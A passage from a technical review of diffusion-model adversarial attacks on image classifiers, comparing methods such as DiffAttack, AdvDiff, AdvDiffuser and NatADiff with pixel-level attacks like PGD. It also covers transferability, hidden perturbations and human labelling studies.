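Wallace and colleagues wanted to avoid adversarial changes, and they report no rate for fooling classifiers. They point out that gradients on pixels can raise a classifier's score for the target class without visibly changing the picture, and they expected gradients on the starting noise to produce changes that people can see. Visible changes would help in studying what a classifier responds to, but they could also turn the pictured object into the target class. In the bird experiment, the prompt and the target class match. When the prompt is "mouse" and the target class is "cat", only the prompt would stop the mouse from turning into a cat.

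### The latent of an existing photograph

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, alter photographs with a method called DiffAttack. They run the DDIM sampler backwards to find a noisy latent from which the model would regenerate the photograph almost exactly. They then adjust this latent for 30 iterations and denoise it into a new picture $x'$. The loss has three terms:

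$$L = 10\,\log p_y(x') + 10{,}000\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar A) + 100\,\|S - S_0\|^2$$

Minimizing the term with $p_y$ lowers the classifier's probability for the correct class $y$, so the attack can result in any wrong label. $\bar A$ is the average cross-attention map between the class name and the picture. For a photograph of a dog, the map is normally bright on the dog and dark elsewhere, and reducing its variance spreads the attention more evenly. Chen and colleagues reason that a diffusion model can also recognise objects, so a picture that confuses it should also confuse classifiers not used in the attack.

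The term with $S$ holds the structure in place. Self-attention compares each location in the picture with the other locations, so its maps record which parts resemble each other and roughly how the picture is laid out. $S_0$ contains the maps for the unaltered photograph, and the loss penalises any departure from them. (The large weights don't mean that one term dominates, since the terms have different natural sizes.)

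Limiting the number of steps that DiffAttack runs backwards seems to protect the picture even more. Chen and colleagues run only five of the sampler's 20 steps in reverse, which leaves most of the layout unchanged. The altered pictures had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 97.9 with ten reversed steps and 66.7 with five. Adding the self-attention term lowered it to 63.5, and a more accurate reconstruction of the photograph lowered it to 62.3. Unaltered photographs scored 57.8.

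On 1,000 photographs, DiffAttack reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 it attacked from 92.7% to 3.7%, and the average accuracy of ten other networks from 89.0% to 39.2%. The best pixel-level attack in the comparison did nearly as well, reducing the average for those ten to 40.9%, but its pictures had a distance of 79.8. When DiffAttack was tested on Inception-v3, adding the cross-attention term lowered the average accuracy of the other networks only from 66.5% to 65.4%.

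Chen and colleagues also tried changing the text embedding, as in SD-NAE, and found that the resulting pictures rarely fooled other classifiers. They report that DiffAttack also transfers poorly when it aims for a specific wrong label. An attack that works on many networks may therefore hide the right class well without adding much evidence for any other. To fool more than one classifier, the cat-furred mouse would need to hide the evidence for a mouse and add evidence for a cat.

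DiffAttack took 28.2 seconds per picture when Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, compared it with their own method.

### The sampling path

AdvDiff steers the latent while the model is generating the picture. It starts from a fact about diffusion models: the predicted noise also indicates how to make the current latent more probable. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the latent, known as the score, is approximately the negative of the predicted noise divided by the noise level:

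$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid c) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\sigma_t}$$

Dai and colleagues want pictures that fit the prompt class $c$ and that the classifier assigns to a target class $y_a$. By Bayes' rule, $\log p(x_t \mid c, y_a)$ equals $\log p(x_t \mid c) + \log p_f(y_a \mid x_t)$ minus a term that doesn't depend on the picture, if we assume that the classifier's answer depends only on the picture. That last term disappears when we take the gradient. With a weight $s$ on the classifier's part, the guided score is

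$$-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\sigma_t} + s\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_t)$$

The first part pulls the latent towards pictures of the prompt class. In practice $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise prediction after classifier-free guidance, which strengthens this pull. The second part pulls it towards pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class. It uses the same log-probability that Clark and colleagues used as a reward, but here the gradient changes the latent instead of the diffusion model's weights.

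AdvDiff applies the two parts in turn. The sampler takes an ordinary denoising step to get $x_{t-1}$, and the classifier then adds a correction:

$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + \eta_t^2\,s\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the standard deviation of the fresh noise that the sampler adds at that step, so the correction shrinks as the picture gets cleaner. Dai and colleagues set $s$ to 0.7 for ImageNet. They give a separate version for DDIM, which adds no fresh noise.

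They also adjust the starting noise. After finishing a picture, they compute the gradient of the target class's log-probability at that picture, add a multiple of it to the starting noise, and generate again, up to five times for ImageNet. This takes much less computation than DOODL because they don't send the gradient back through the denoising steps. But they assume that a useful change to the finished picture is also a useful change to the noise, which is only roughly true.

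One weakness of this method is that the classifier must classify unfinished images, although it was trained on clean photographs. Dai and colleagues found that the guidance had little effect in the early steps, when the latent is mostly noise. The classifier therefore mainly influences the later steps, which could favour texture, as when DRaFT backpropagates through only the last few steps.

Only the class label given to the generator keeps the right object in the picture. Dai and colleagues report that AdvDiff tends to combine features of the target class with the original object, which sounds much like cat fur on a mouse, while an older attack based on a generative adversarial network (GAN) more often drew the target class itself. They support this with statistics on whole sets of pictures, which don't show whether a particular picture still depicts its class. Precision, roughly the share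 of generated pictures that resemble real ones, fell from 0.94 to 0.90 with AdvDiff and from 0.95 to 0.81 with the GAN.

AdvDiff fooled the ResNet-50 99.8% of the time and took 9.2 seconds per picture. The same pictures fooled a deeper ResNet only 20.5% of the time, Inception-v3 14.9% and a vision transformer 17.8%. They fooled a fourth network, BEiT, 78.8% of the time, but so did the pictures from the other diffusion attacks, which suggests that BEiT often misread generated pictures anyway. A version without a target class transferred better, fooling the deeper ResNet 52.0% of the time, but its picture quality was somewhat lower. Most of the errors found by the targeted version therefore seem to be specific to the network that supplied the gradient, so they are weak evidence about convolutional classifiers in general.

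Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *AdvDiffuser*, also intervene at every denoising step, but they attack each intermediate picture much as one would attack a photograph. After each step, they adjust the picture along the classifier's gradient until the classifier mislabels it or they reach the iteration limit. They keep this change smaller than the noise at that step, and the next denoising step removes its most conspicuous traces. For ImageNet, they use 400 denoising steps with up to 25 iterations each, for a total of up to 10,000 gradient computations per picture.

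AdvDiffuser can work from scratch or from a photograph. With a photograph, it also protects the main object. Chen, Gao and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which computes a map $m$ of the regions that contribute most to the classifier's score for the right class. They then combine the attacked picture $\hat x_{t-1}$ with a noisy copy of the photograph $x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1}$:

$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1} + (1 - m) \odot \hat x_{t-1}$$

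The attack preserves the photograph where $m$ is close to 1 and can change it freely where $m$ is close to 0. Without a photograph, $m$ is 0 everywhere, and only the generator's class label keeps the intended object in the picture.

The mask makes the picture more likely to keep its label, but because the attack mostly changes the background, it will tend to find errors that depend on the background. For example, it would be unlikely to give a mouse a cat's fur, even if the classifier relied entirely on fur.

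Chen, Gao and colleagues report success rates close to 100% against classifiers trained to resist attacks. In their comparison for pictures made from scratch, which used faces, AdvDiffuser fooled a gender classifier 99.1% of the time and took 12.8 seconds per picture. Dai and colleagues reimplemented the method for ImageNet and found that it fooled a ResNet-50 95.4% of the time and took 38.6 seconds per picture.

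### When only the label is available

All of these methods need the classifier's gradient. AdvDiffEdit, introduced by Wang and Cullina (2026) in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, uses only whether the classifier's label is wrong. It adds noise to the latent of a photograph and has the diffusion model redraw the image. How far the result departs from the photograph depends on the strength $t$, the fraction of the noise schedule applied.

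The search begins at a strength of 0.3 with up to 50 random draws of noise. Fully denoising each one would take too long, so Wang and Cullina classify the one-jump guess at the clean picture, $\hat x_0$, instead. If none of the guesses gets a wrong label, they raise the strength and try again. Once a guess gets a wrong label, they make small random changes to its noise and keep those that bring the picture closer to the photograph without restoring the right label. Then they run the remaining denoising steps. If these undo the error, the search repeats at a lower strength.

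AdvDiffEdit fooled a ResNet-50 on 96.8% of 1,000 photographs, using about 1,000 queries and 24.1 seconds per picture. The altered pictures fooled three other networks 59.5% of the time on average, close to the 61.7% that Wang and Cullina measured for DiffAttack, which uses gradients. Pictures altered by HopSkipJump, a pixel-level attack that also uses only the classifier's labels, fooled them 7.1% of the time. The same three networks misclassified unaltered photographs about as often in Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack tests, so the pixel-level changes apparently didn't transfer at all.

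The high success rate depends on letting the model redraw much of the image. Wang and Cullina cap the strength at 0.6 to limit changes of meaning. With a cap of 0.3, the attack succeeded on only 5.4% of photographs, and with 0.5 on 72.4%. They don't report a check by human viewers, or how often a single random redraw at the same strength changes the label. If one random redraw in 20 fooled the classifier, a search over 50 of them would find an error 92% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{50}$). The search could then be collecting mistakes that the classifier makes on this generator's pictures anyway, which would still be informative, but different from finding errors that had to be built up with gradients.

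### A reusable generator or one picture at a time

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) groups this literature in a similar way. It covers eighteen papers on attacks against image classifiers, face recognition and object detectors. It places DiffAttack among the methods that change a latent, and AdvDiff, AdvDiffuser and Collins and colleagues' NatADiff among those that guide the sampler. SD-NAE, DOODL and AdvDiffEdit aren't among the eighteen, and the survey has no separate category for changing the text embedding.

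The methods also differ in what can be reused afterwards to study the classifier. DRaFT produces a tuned generator that can make new images without the classifier. AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser can also make any number of new images, but they need the classifier's gradient for each one. SD-NAE produces an altered word vector that might work with other starting noises, but Lin and colleagues optimized each vector for a single noise and don't report trying it on others.

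Tuning the generator takes more time up front. In the hour and a half that DRaFT's small-scale runs take, AdvDiff could make nearly 600 pictures and SD-NAE about 90, ignoring differences in hardware. For a few dozen examples, a frozen generator is therefore faster. A tuned generator is better for finding a pattern that holds over many pictures, because one set of weight changes has to work for all of them, while a method that optimizes each picture separately can exploit a different quirk every time.

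The success rates below are for a ResNet-50. Only the SD-NAE rate excludes images that, in a person's judgment, no longer show the intended class, so its lower rate doesn't mean the method is worse.

| Method | What changes | What it yields | Success rate | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | Generator's weights | Reusable generator | Not reported | Ordinary sampling, after about 1.5 hours of tuning |
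| SD-NAE (Lin and colleagues) | Token embedding of the class name | One picture at a time | 43.5% | About 1 minute |
| DOODL (Wallace and colleagues) | Starting noise | One picture at a time | Not tested as an attack | 7.5 to 37.5 minutes |
| DiffAttack (Chen and colleagues) | Latent of a photograph | One altered photograph at a time | 96.3% | 28 to 32 seconds |
| AdvDiff (Dai and colleagues) | Latent at each denoising step, and starting noise | New pictures on demand, with the classifier's gradient | 99.8% | 9.2 seconds |
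| AdvDiffuser (Chen, Gao and colleagues) | Picture at each denoising step | New pictures or altered photographs, with the classifier's gradient | 95.4% | 38.6 seconds |
| AdvDiffEdit (Wang and Cullina) | Noise added to a photograph | One altered photograph at a time, using labels only | 96.8% | 24.1 seconds |

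## How do these images differ from pixel-level adversarial examples?

A pixel-level attack changes a photograph too little for people to notice. Tuning a diffusion model can visibly change an animal's fur, so people can look at the result and guess what misled the classifier. That guess may be wrong, because a generated image can also contain a pixel-level perturbation that nobody sees, and this may have caused the error instead.

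### How small changes add up

The attacker takes a photograph $x$ and looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the classifier output a wrong class $\tilde y$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\ \tilde y)$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy for the wrong class, and the constraint means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Dai and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, or eight levels on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, when they ran pixel-level attacks to compare with their own method.

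Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues published in 2018, is a standard way to solve this problem. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel a small fixed distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(k)} - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, \tilde y)\Big)$$

The step size is $\eta$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit.

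A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose its cat score is a weighted sum of its inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and we can assume that the weights have an average size of 0.01, some of them positive and some negative. The attacker raises each input by 1/255 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 1/255 where the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way:

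$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If the other scores stay the same, this raises the probability of "cat" from 1% to 79%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.015 if the weights are all equal in size. This is why ordinary camera noise rarely changes a label, and why the attacker needs the gradient.

When the pixels change slightly, ResNet-50's scores change roughly in proportion, even though the network isn't linear. The proportions change as the image changes, so PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

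### Features that people can't see

The linear example doesn't explain why a trained classifier's weights would respond to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns help classify ordinary photographs.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

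$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust.

To see how a feature can be very useful and also very fragile, imagine that every pixel in a cat picture is on average half a brightness level above some midpoint, and every pixel in a mouse picture half a level below it. The pixels also vary independently, with a standard deviation of 50 levels. A single pixel is then almost worthless for telling the classes apart. But averaging all 150,528 values reduces the variation to about 0.13 levels, and a classifier that uses this average makes a mistake about once in 19,000 pictures. The average is a feature with $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \approx 0.97$. An attacker who shifts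 every pixel by one level turns that into $-0.97$, and nobody looking at the picture would notice. (Real pixels aren't independent, so real examples are less extreme.)

Ordinary training only improves accuracy, so it does not penalize a classifier for using such features. To show that real classifiers use them, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They chose a target class for each photograph, added a small perturbation until a standard classifier assigned the photograph to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that people would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

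On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the new classifier scored 63.3% with randomly chosen target classes. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. The perturbation was the only consistent link between these pictures and their new labels, so it must have contained information that also applies to ordinary photographs.

This test may be flawed, because the perturbation could also have altered visible features slightly. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled the images by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. A classifier that relied on visible features would then learn to call dog-shaped things cats and get real dogs wrong. The new classifier still scored 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% for the first test and 64.4% for the second.

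A pixel-level perturbation may exploit either something the classifier learned from its data or an accident of its training run, and we can't tell which by looking at it. Ilyas and colleagues cite an experiment by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier couldn't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning that they exploit weaknesses in one particular set of weights.

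Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as classifiers rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that both make sense to people and are faithful to the classifier. This is a problem for anyone trying to infer a classifier's bias from an image. A person who sees cat-like fur on a mouse will naturally explain the label by the fur, since it is the only evidence for "cat" they can see, but the classifier may have used other evidence as well, or instead.

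It is less clear how separate the two kinds of evidence are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some of these features are small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are entangled with the patterns behind robust features. They may therefore be easier to interpret than the perturbations suggest. If so, a perturbation towards "cat" could contain faint fragments of real fur texture, and no sharp line would separate a hidden perturbation from a visible change to the animal's coat.

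### The two kinds of image side by side

| | Pixel-level attack (PGD) | Tuned generator (DRaFT) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker optimizes | The pixels of one picture | Weights that affect every picture |
| Limit on the change | A maximum for each pixel | None on the picture itself |
| Starting point | A photograph with a known label | A prompt and random noise |
| What a person sees | Usually no change | Cat-like texture on the animal |
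| Effect on other classifiers | Weak, though other pixel-level attacks do better | Not reported |

A pixel-level attack starts from a photograph, which gives researchers a known label and an unaltered picture for comparison. Dai and colleagues say a clear comparison between the two kinds of attack is impossible because generated pictures have no such original. If the generator has been tuned, researchers can create a partial substitute by running it with its original weights and the same starting noise. However, the "before" and "after" pictures may differ in pose, background and colour as well as in the feature of interest.

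The limit on each pixel also lets researchers compare classifiers fairly, by holding every attack to the same limit. A tuned generator has no equivalent limit on how far it may move from its original pictures. But it can make changes that people can describe, while a pixel-level perturbation usually looks like noise even when amplified enough to see.

### A hidden perturbation in a generated picture

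Collins and colleagues argue that this advantage is partly an illusion when researchers steer a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier. They generated pictures from the same noise with and without plain guidance, in which the classifier's gradient pushes the latent at each denoising step, as in AdvDiff. The two versions looked nearly identical, but the classifier mislabeled the guided one. The guidance had in effect added a pixel-level perturbation to a picture the model would have produced anyway.

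They suggest an explanation but don't claim to have proved it. The diffusion model pulls the latent towards realistic pictures, while the classifier pushes it towards the nearest picture that would get the target label. For an ordinary classifier, pictures it mislabels lie imperceptibly close to almost any realistic picture, as PGD demonstrates. So the easiest way to satisfy both is a realistic mouse with a perturbation too faint to see, since drawing cat features would need a much larger change.

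Dai and colleagues also describe the change at each step as unnoticeable, which they consider a strength because it preserves image quality. But they found that the finished pictures tend to combine features of both classes, which doesn't fit a purely hidden perturbation. The two groups' results may differ because they ran the method differently. Dai and colleagues used a generator that takes ImageNet classes as input. Collins and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and switched plain guidance on only at timestep 200 of 1,000. By then the model has already settled most of the picture, which leaves little room for anything except small changes.

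Tuning the generator's weights doesn't prevent the problem, even though the same change has to work for many pictures. Beerens and Higham tuned a generator so that a classifier mislabeled nearly every tench it produced, and they couldn't tell these pictures from the originals by eye.

*Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) used DRaFT to tune an ImageNet generator that needs only two denoising steps. The reward was how well its pictures matched a word such as "red" or "Picasso" according to CLIP. When the researchers sent the gradient through only the last step, the bullfinch in the example pictures kept its form and only the fine detail changed. They call some of these changes, including red shadows and patchy textures, adversarial artifacts that exploit CLIP. The artifacts were visible, and one step out of two changes a picture far more than one out of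 50, so the result doesn't establish what happened to the mouse. But it shows that DRaFT can raise a reward through surface detail that has little to do with what the reward was meant to measure.

Tuning could have given Clark and colleagues' mouse images both some cat-like fur and a faint pattern that accounts for most of the cat score, so the visible fur isn't evidence against a hidden perturbation.

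### How NatADiff discourages hidden perturbations

Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to produce errors with visible causes, similar to those in real photographs. In their example, ResNet-50 labelled a school bus "snowplow", apparently because the bus was driving beside banks of snow. NatADiff needs no tuning. It steers Stable Diffusion 1.5 during sampling, as AdvDiff does, but adds three remedies.

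The first is to average over image transformations. At each guided step, NatADiff makes the one-jump guess at the clean picture, $\hat x_0$, and applies a set of transformations $\mathcal{T}_1, \dots, \mathcal{T}_n$ to it. It averages the classifier's scores $h$ over these versions before computing the gradient:

$$g = \nabla_{x_t} \log p_{\tilde y}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h\big(\mathcal{T}_i(\hat x_0)\big)\Big)$$

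A pixel-level perturbation usually depends on exact alignment with the classifier's filters, which rotating or cropping the picture disturbs. A visible feature such as fur is still recognisable after a small rotation. Averaging the gradient over rotated and cropped versions of the picture therefore favours changes that work in many of them, and these are more likely to be visible.

Collins and colleagues found that this wasn't enough by itself. Without nearby hidden perturbations to exploit, the gradient sometimes pushed the sample away from realistic pictures altogether. Their second remedy is to guide the model towards the overlap of the two classes. To turn a tiger into something that a classifier labels "toilet paper", they use both the prompt "tiger" and the prompt "toilet paper and tiger". The predicted noise becomes

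$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_{y} + \mu\,\rho\,v_{y \cap \tilde y}$$

Each $v$ is the prediction with that prompt minus the prediction with an empty one, as in classifier-free guidance. Collins and colleagues set $\omega$ and $\rho$ to 7.5 and $\mu$ to 0.2, so the tiger prompt gets a weight of 6 and the combined prompt 1.5. The classifier's gradient is then added to these terms. A larger $\mu$ fooled more classifiers, but it sometimes produced both objects side by side or replaced the tiger completely.

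The third remedy, time-travel sampling, protects image quality. After a denoising step, the sampler adds enough noise to return to the previous noise level and then denoises again. NatADiff runs each step five times between timesteps 800 and 500. The repeats give the diffusion model several chances to turn an awkward combination into a plausible picture.

If the finished picture doesn't fool the classifier, NatADiff repeats the process with stronger guidance, up to five attempts in all. It takes about 103 seconds per picture, compared with 13.5 seconds for plain guidance and 0.3 seconds for PGD.

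The combined prompt makes NatADiff less suited to studying a particular classifier. Because the prompt names the target class, features of that class can appear whether or not the classifier responds to them. If NatADiff drew a mouse with cat's fur, the fur might be there only because the prompt mentioned a cat. Clark and colleagues' prompts named only the animal that the picture was supposed to show. Collins and colleagues consider it an advantage that NatADiff doesn't depend entirely on one classifier's gradient, and it is one when the goal is to fool many classifiers.

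### How well the pictures fool other classifiers

Collins and colleagues used each method to attack a ResNet-50, then tested the resulting pictures on that network and eight others. One of the eight was an adversarially trained ResNet, meaning it was trained on pixel-level adversarial examples to resist them. The table gives the percentage of pictures the classifiers got wrong. The averages for the other eight are calculated from the individual results.

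| Attack | ResNet-50 | Average of the other eight | Average of all nine | Adversarially trained ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs) | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| PGD | 99.4 | 7.3 | 17.6 | 4.9 |
| Plain guidance, targeted | 99.6 | 31.4 | 39.0 | 31.4 |
| Plain guidance, untargeted | 99.9 | 38.9 | 45.7 | 38.7 |
| NatADiff, targeted | 96.9 | 51.8 | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| NatADiff, untargeted | 99.3 | 64.3 | 68.2 | 65.3 |

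PGD's average of 17.6% comes almost entirely from the network it attacked, a ResNet-50. The other eight networks misclassified its images only slightly more often than unaltered photographs, so the perturbations seem to have been mostly specific to that ResNet-50. The best pixel-level attack in Chen and colleagues' comparison transferred nearly as well as DiffAttack, so PGD is a weak baseline for transfer and doesn't represent pixel-level attacks in general.

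Even the "untargeted" versions of plain guidance and NatADiff aim for a particular class. Collins and colleagues picked the wrong class whose name was most similar to the right one according to CLIP. They acknowledge that the resulting errors can be subtle, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another. Other classifiers may well confuse such similar classes without any adversarial guidance, and any wrong label counts as a success. The targeted versions aim for a random class, so they are a better comparison for turning "mouse" into "cat". In the targeted versions, NatADiff's advantage over plain guidance on the other eight networks is about 20 percentage points.

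Collins and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out where its advantage comes from. The targeted success rate on all nine networks fell from 56.8% to 48.7% without the averaging over transformations, and to 52.1% without the combined prompt. Both figures are well above the 39.0% for plain guidance, so the remaining differences must matter too. These include time-travel sampling and the earlier start of NatADiff's classifier guidance, at timestep 700 instead of 200. They don't report success rates that would separate the effects of these two, so a fairer test would give plain guidance the same early start.

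The evidence that NatADiff's pictures resemble natural errors is mixed. By Fréchet Inception Distance, the targeted pictures were closer to ImageNet-A, the set of misclassified photographs, than those from plain guidance were (77.3 compared with 92.4). The untargeted pictures, which had the highest success rates, were further away (95.9 compared with 92.7).

### How much of this is ordinary error?

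Collins and colleagues repeated the targeted attack with plain guidance, taking the gradient from Inception-v3 and then from a vision transformer, ViT-H. Whichever network they attacked, each of the others misclassified between 25.8% and 39.5% of the pictures. ResNet-152 misclassified 32.1% of the pictures made against ResNet-50 and 33.4% of those made against ViT-H. This is odd because ResNet-152 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, while ViT-H has a completely different architecture, so ResNet-152 should be more vulnerable to the pictures made against ResNet-50.

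If the guidance were exploiting features that classifiers share, similar networks should make more errors on each other's pictures. A simpler explanation is that these classifiers all misclassify roughly 30% of Stable Diffusion's pictures even without an attack. The proper control would be to generate pictures for the same prompts without classifier guidance and count the errors, but Collins and colleagues don't report this. Their 5.7% baseline comes from photographs, so the high error rate on ordinary generated pictures is an inference.

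Two other results support this. When Collins and colleagues ran NatADiff with very weak guidance, the average error rate was still between 29% and 34%, depending on the source network. These tests used only 50 pictures per setting and still included the combined prompt, so they are a rough guide. Lin and colleagues had to drop most of their ImageNet classes because a ResNet-50 made too many errors on unmodified generated pictures.

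If the baseline is about 30%, targeted plain guidance hardly transfers, and the attack accounts for about 20 points of NatADiff's 51.8%. The attack's real contribution may be smaller, because NatADiff's targeted images look less like ordinary ImageNet photographs than those from plain guidance do, and lower quality might cause errors by itself. Collins and colleagues say that visible artefacts inflated the success rate when they attacked ViT-H in this way.

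### Testing for a hidden perturbation

The simplest test is to crop or rotate the picture slightly and classify it again. Collins and colleagues averaged a classifier's probabilities over cropped, rotated and greyscale versions of each picture. For targeted plain guidance, this reduced the success rate on the ResNet-50 from 99.6% to 35.2%, while the average for the other eight networks fell only from 31.4% to 30.4%. The ResNet-50 was then fooled only slightly more often than the other networks, which is what we should expect if a fragile perturbation had caused most of its errors. NatADiff's targeted pictures still fooled it 85.7% of the time with the same averaging.

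A picture can survive this test even when the cause of the error isn't visible. The same transformations reduced PGD's success rate from 99.4% to 14.5%, but AutoAttack, a stronger pixel-level attack, still fooled the ResNet-50 79.4% of the time. Collins and colleagues also tried DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it. This lowered AutoAttack's rate to 23.5%, but the cleaning also damaged some of the pictures, raising the other eight networks' average error on them from 8.2% to 23.6%. Since the ResNet-50 did about as well as the other networks, its remaining errors probably came from this damage and not from the attack.

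If the suspected cue is the texture of the fur, a blur strong enough to remove a hidden perturbation may remove that texture too. If the label "cat" then disappears, either the perturbation or the texture could have been responsible for it. Saving the picture as a fairly high-quality JPEG removes less detail, and cropping and rotation leave the fur largely intact. Each test should also include the "before" picture from the same starting noise, to show what the blur or compression does to an ordinary generated mouse.

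The best way to check for a blind spot in one set of weights is to try a second classifier. If several independently trained networks also label the mouse "cat", the label isn't just an accident of one ResNet-50. The networks could still share a non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, so it makes sense to combine this test with the others. For the mouse, the researchers would also have to count how often the second network outputs "cat" before and after tuning. Counting wrong labels wouldn't help, because ImageNet has no correct label for the animal and every output would be wrong.

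A more direct test would limit the difference between the "before" and "after" pictures to, say, eight brightness levels per pixel, add it to the "before" picture, and classify the result. If the classifier labels the result "cat", changes too faint to notice are enough to produce the label, and the visible fur may be incidental. The test requires the animal to be in the same position in both pictures, which seems feasible because the tuned generator left the shapes mostly unchanged.

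In the main text of the DRaFT paper, Clark and colleagues don't report blurring, cropping or re-encoding the cat pictures, or testing them on another classifier. Re-encoding would have been easy, since they used JPEG compression in another reward. Without such a test, we don't know whether the label changed because of the fur or because of a pixel-level perturbation that appeared with it.

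## Do the images still show what the prompt asked for?

The ResNet-50's "cat" label is an error only if people don't see a cat in the image. If the image does show a cat, it can't support any conclusion about fur. Clark and colleagues leave readers to judge by eye whether the images show cats.

### Where the right label comes from

An image made by a pixel-level attack keeps the label of its source photograph. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) use the label that people gave the clean photograph and explicitly assume that a small perturbation can't change the true class. They concede that "true class" is hard to define even then, because an altered photograph no longer records a real scene. An image generated from scratch never recorded a real scene, and its prompt is only a request for what the image should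 show.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) define the human label as the answer people give most often. An attack succeeds only if the human label is the same for a photograph and its altered version, and the classifier gives the altered version a label that differs from the human one. The photograph must also have exactly one correct label. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by moving the classifier from one valid label to another.

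Their definition excludes pictures made from scratch, but we can adapt it by requiring that the most common human answer be the prompt class. The mouse picture can't meet the condition of having one correct label, because ImageNet has no label for the animal. The share of people who say "cat" therefore matters most for this picture, because someone who says "rat" or "hamster" still disagrees with the classifier.

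### What researchers asked people

The most direct check is to ask people to name the object. Song and colleagues had workers label each generated image as one of the ten digits, or as "N/A" if none fitted. The majority vote matched the intended digit for 87% to 89% of the images. On real handwritten digits, 99.6% of the majority votes were correct, so careless workers can't explain the shortfall. The generator might, since some of its digits may be illegible even without an attack. Its ordinary output would therefore have been a better control than real digits.

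Agreement was higher in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), which used 4,800 GAN images from twelve classes, ten of which were types of scene. Three workers labelled each image, and 99.2% of the majority votes matched the intended class. The match rate was 99.7% for images with changes to fine noise and 98.7% for images with coarser style changes, though a few images in the second group were unrecognisable.

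Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, altered 200 handwritten digits towards each of the nine wrong classes. Five annotators, given ten seconds per image, named the original digit 92.6% of the time, compared with 88.4% for images altered with PGD. The researchers had adjusted every method until about 90% of its images kept their digit, which makes the attack success rates easier to compare but also largely fixed the level of human agreement in advance.

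They also generated more images than they needed and favoured those that a second classifier still assigned to the original digit. Song and colleagues built a similar check into their loss. Checking with a second classifier is an easy way to protect the label, but it tends to discard images that would fool several networks, and the classifier's label may differ from a person's.

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik tested whether people notice that an ImageNet photograph has been altered, which is separate from what they think it shows. Annotators saw an original next to its altered version and had to pick the one that a computer had modified. At the weakest of three attack settings, they picked wrongly 31.2% of the time; random guessing would give 50%. Annotators would spot the alteration if a dog's fur had turned blue, even though the picture still showed a dog, and they might miss it if an attack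 had replaced the dog with a flawless cat.

The much larger study by Fazlija and colleagues has the same limitation. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack counted as imperceptible if the average ratings for real and altered photographs were demonstrably within 0.2 points of each other. None of the six attacks passed, including DiffAttack and the method of Zhang, Zhang and Wischik. This is a problem for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but an image of a mouse with conspicuous cat fur could fail the same test and still be a valid example of a classifier's error.

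Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, come closer to asking about the object itself. They fine-tune a diffusion model on about 30 pictures of one particular object, such as a certain corgi, then steer it to make new pictures of that object, possibly with a different pose or background, that a ResNet-50 assigns to a chosen wrong class. The method draws ten samples for each picture. Among samples for which the classifier ranks the target class equally high, a "conservative" version keeps the one with the lowest target probability, and an "aggressive" version keeps the one with the highest.

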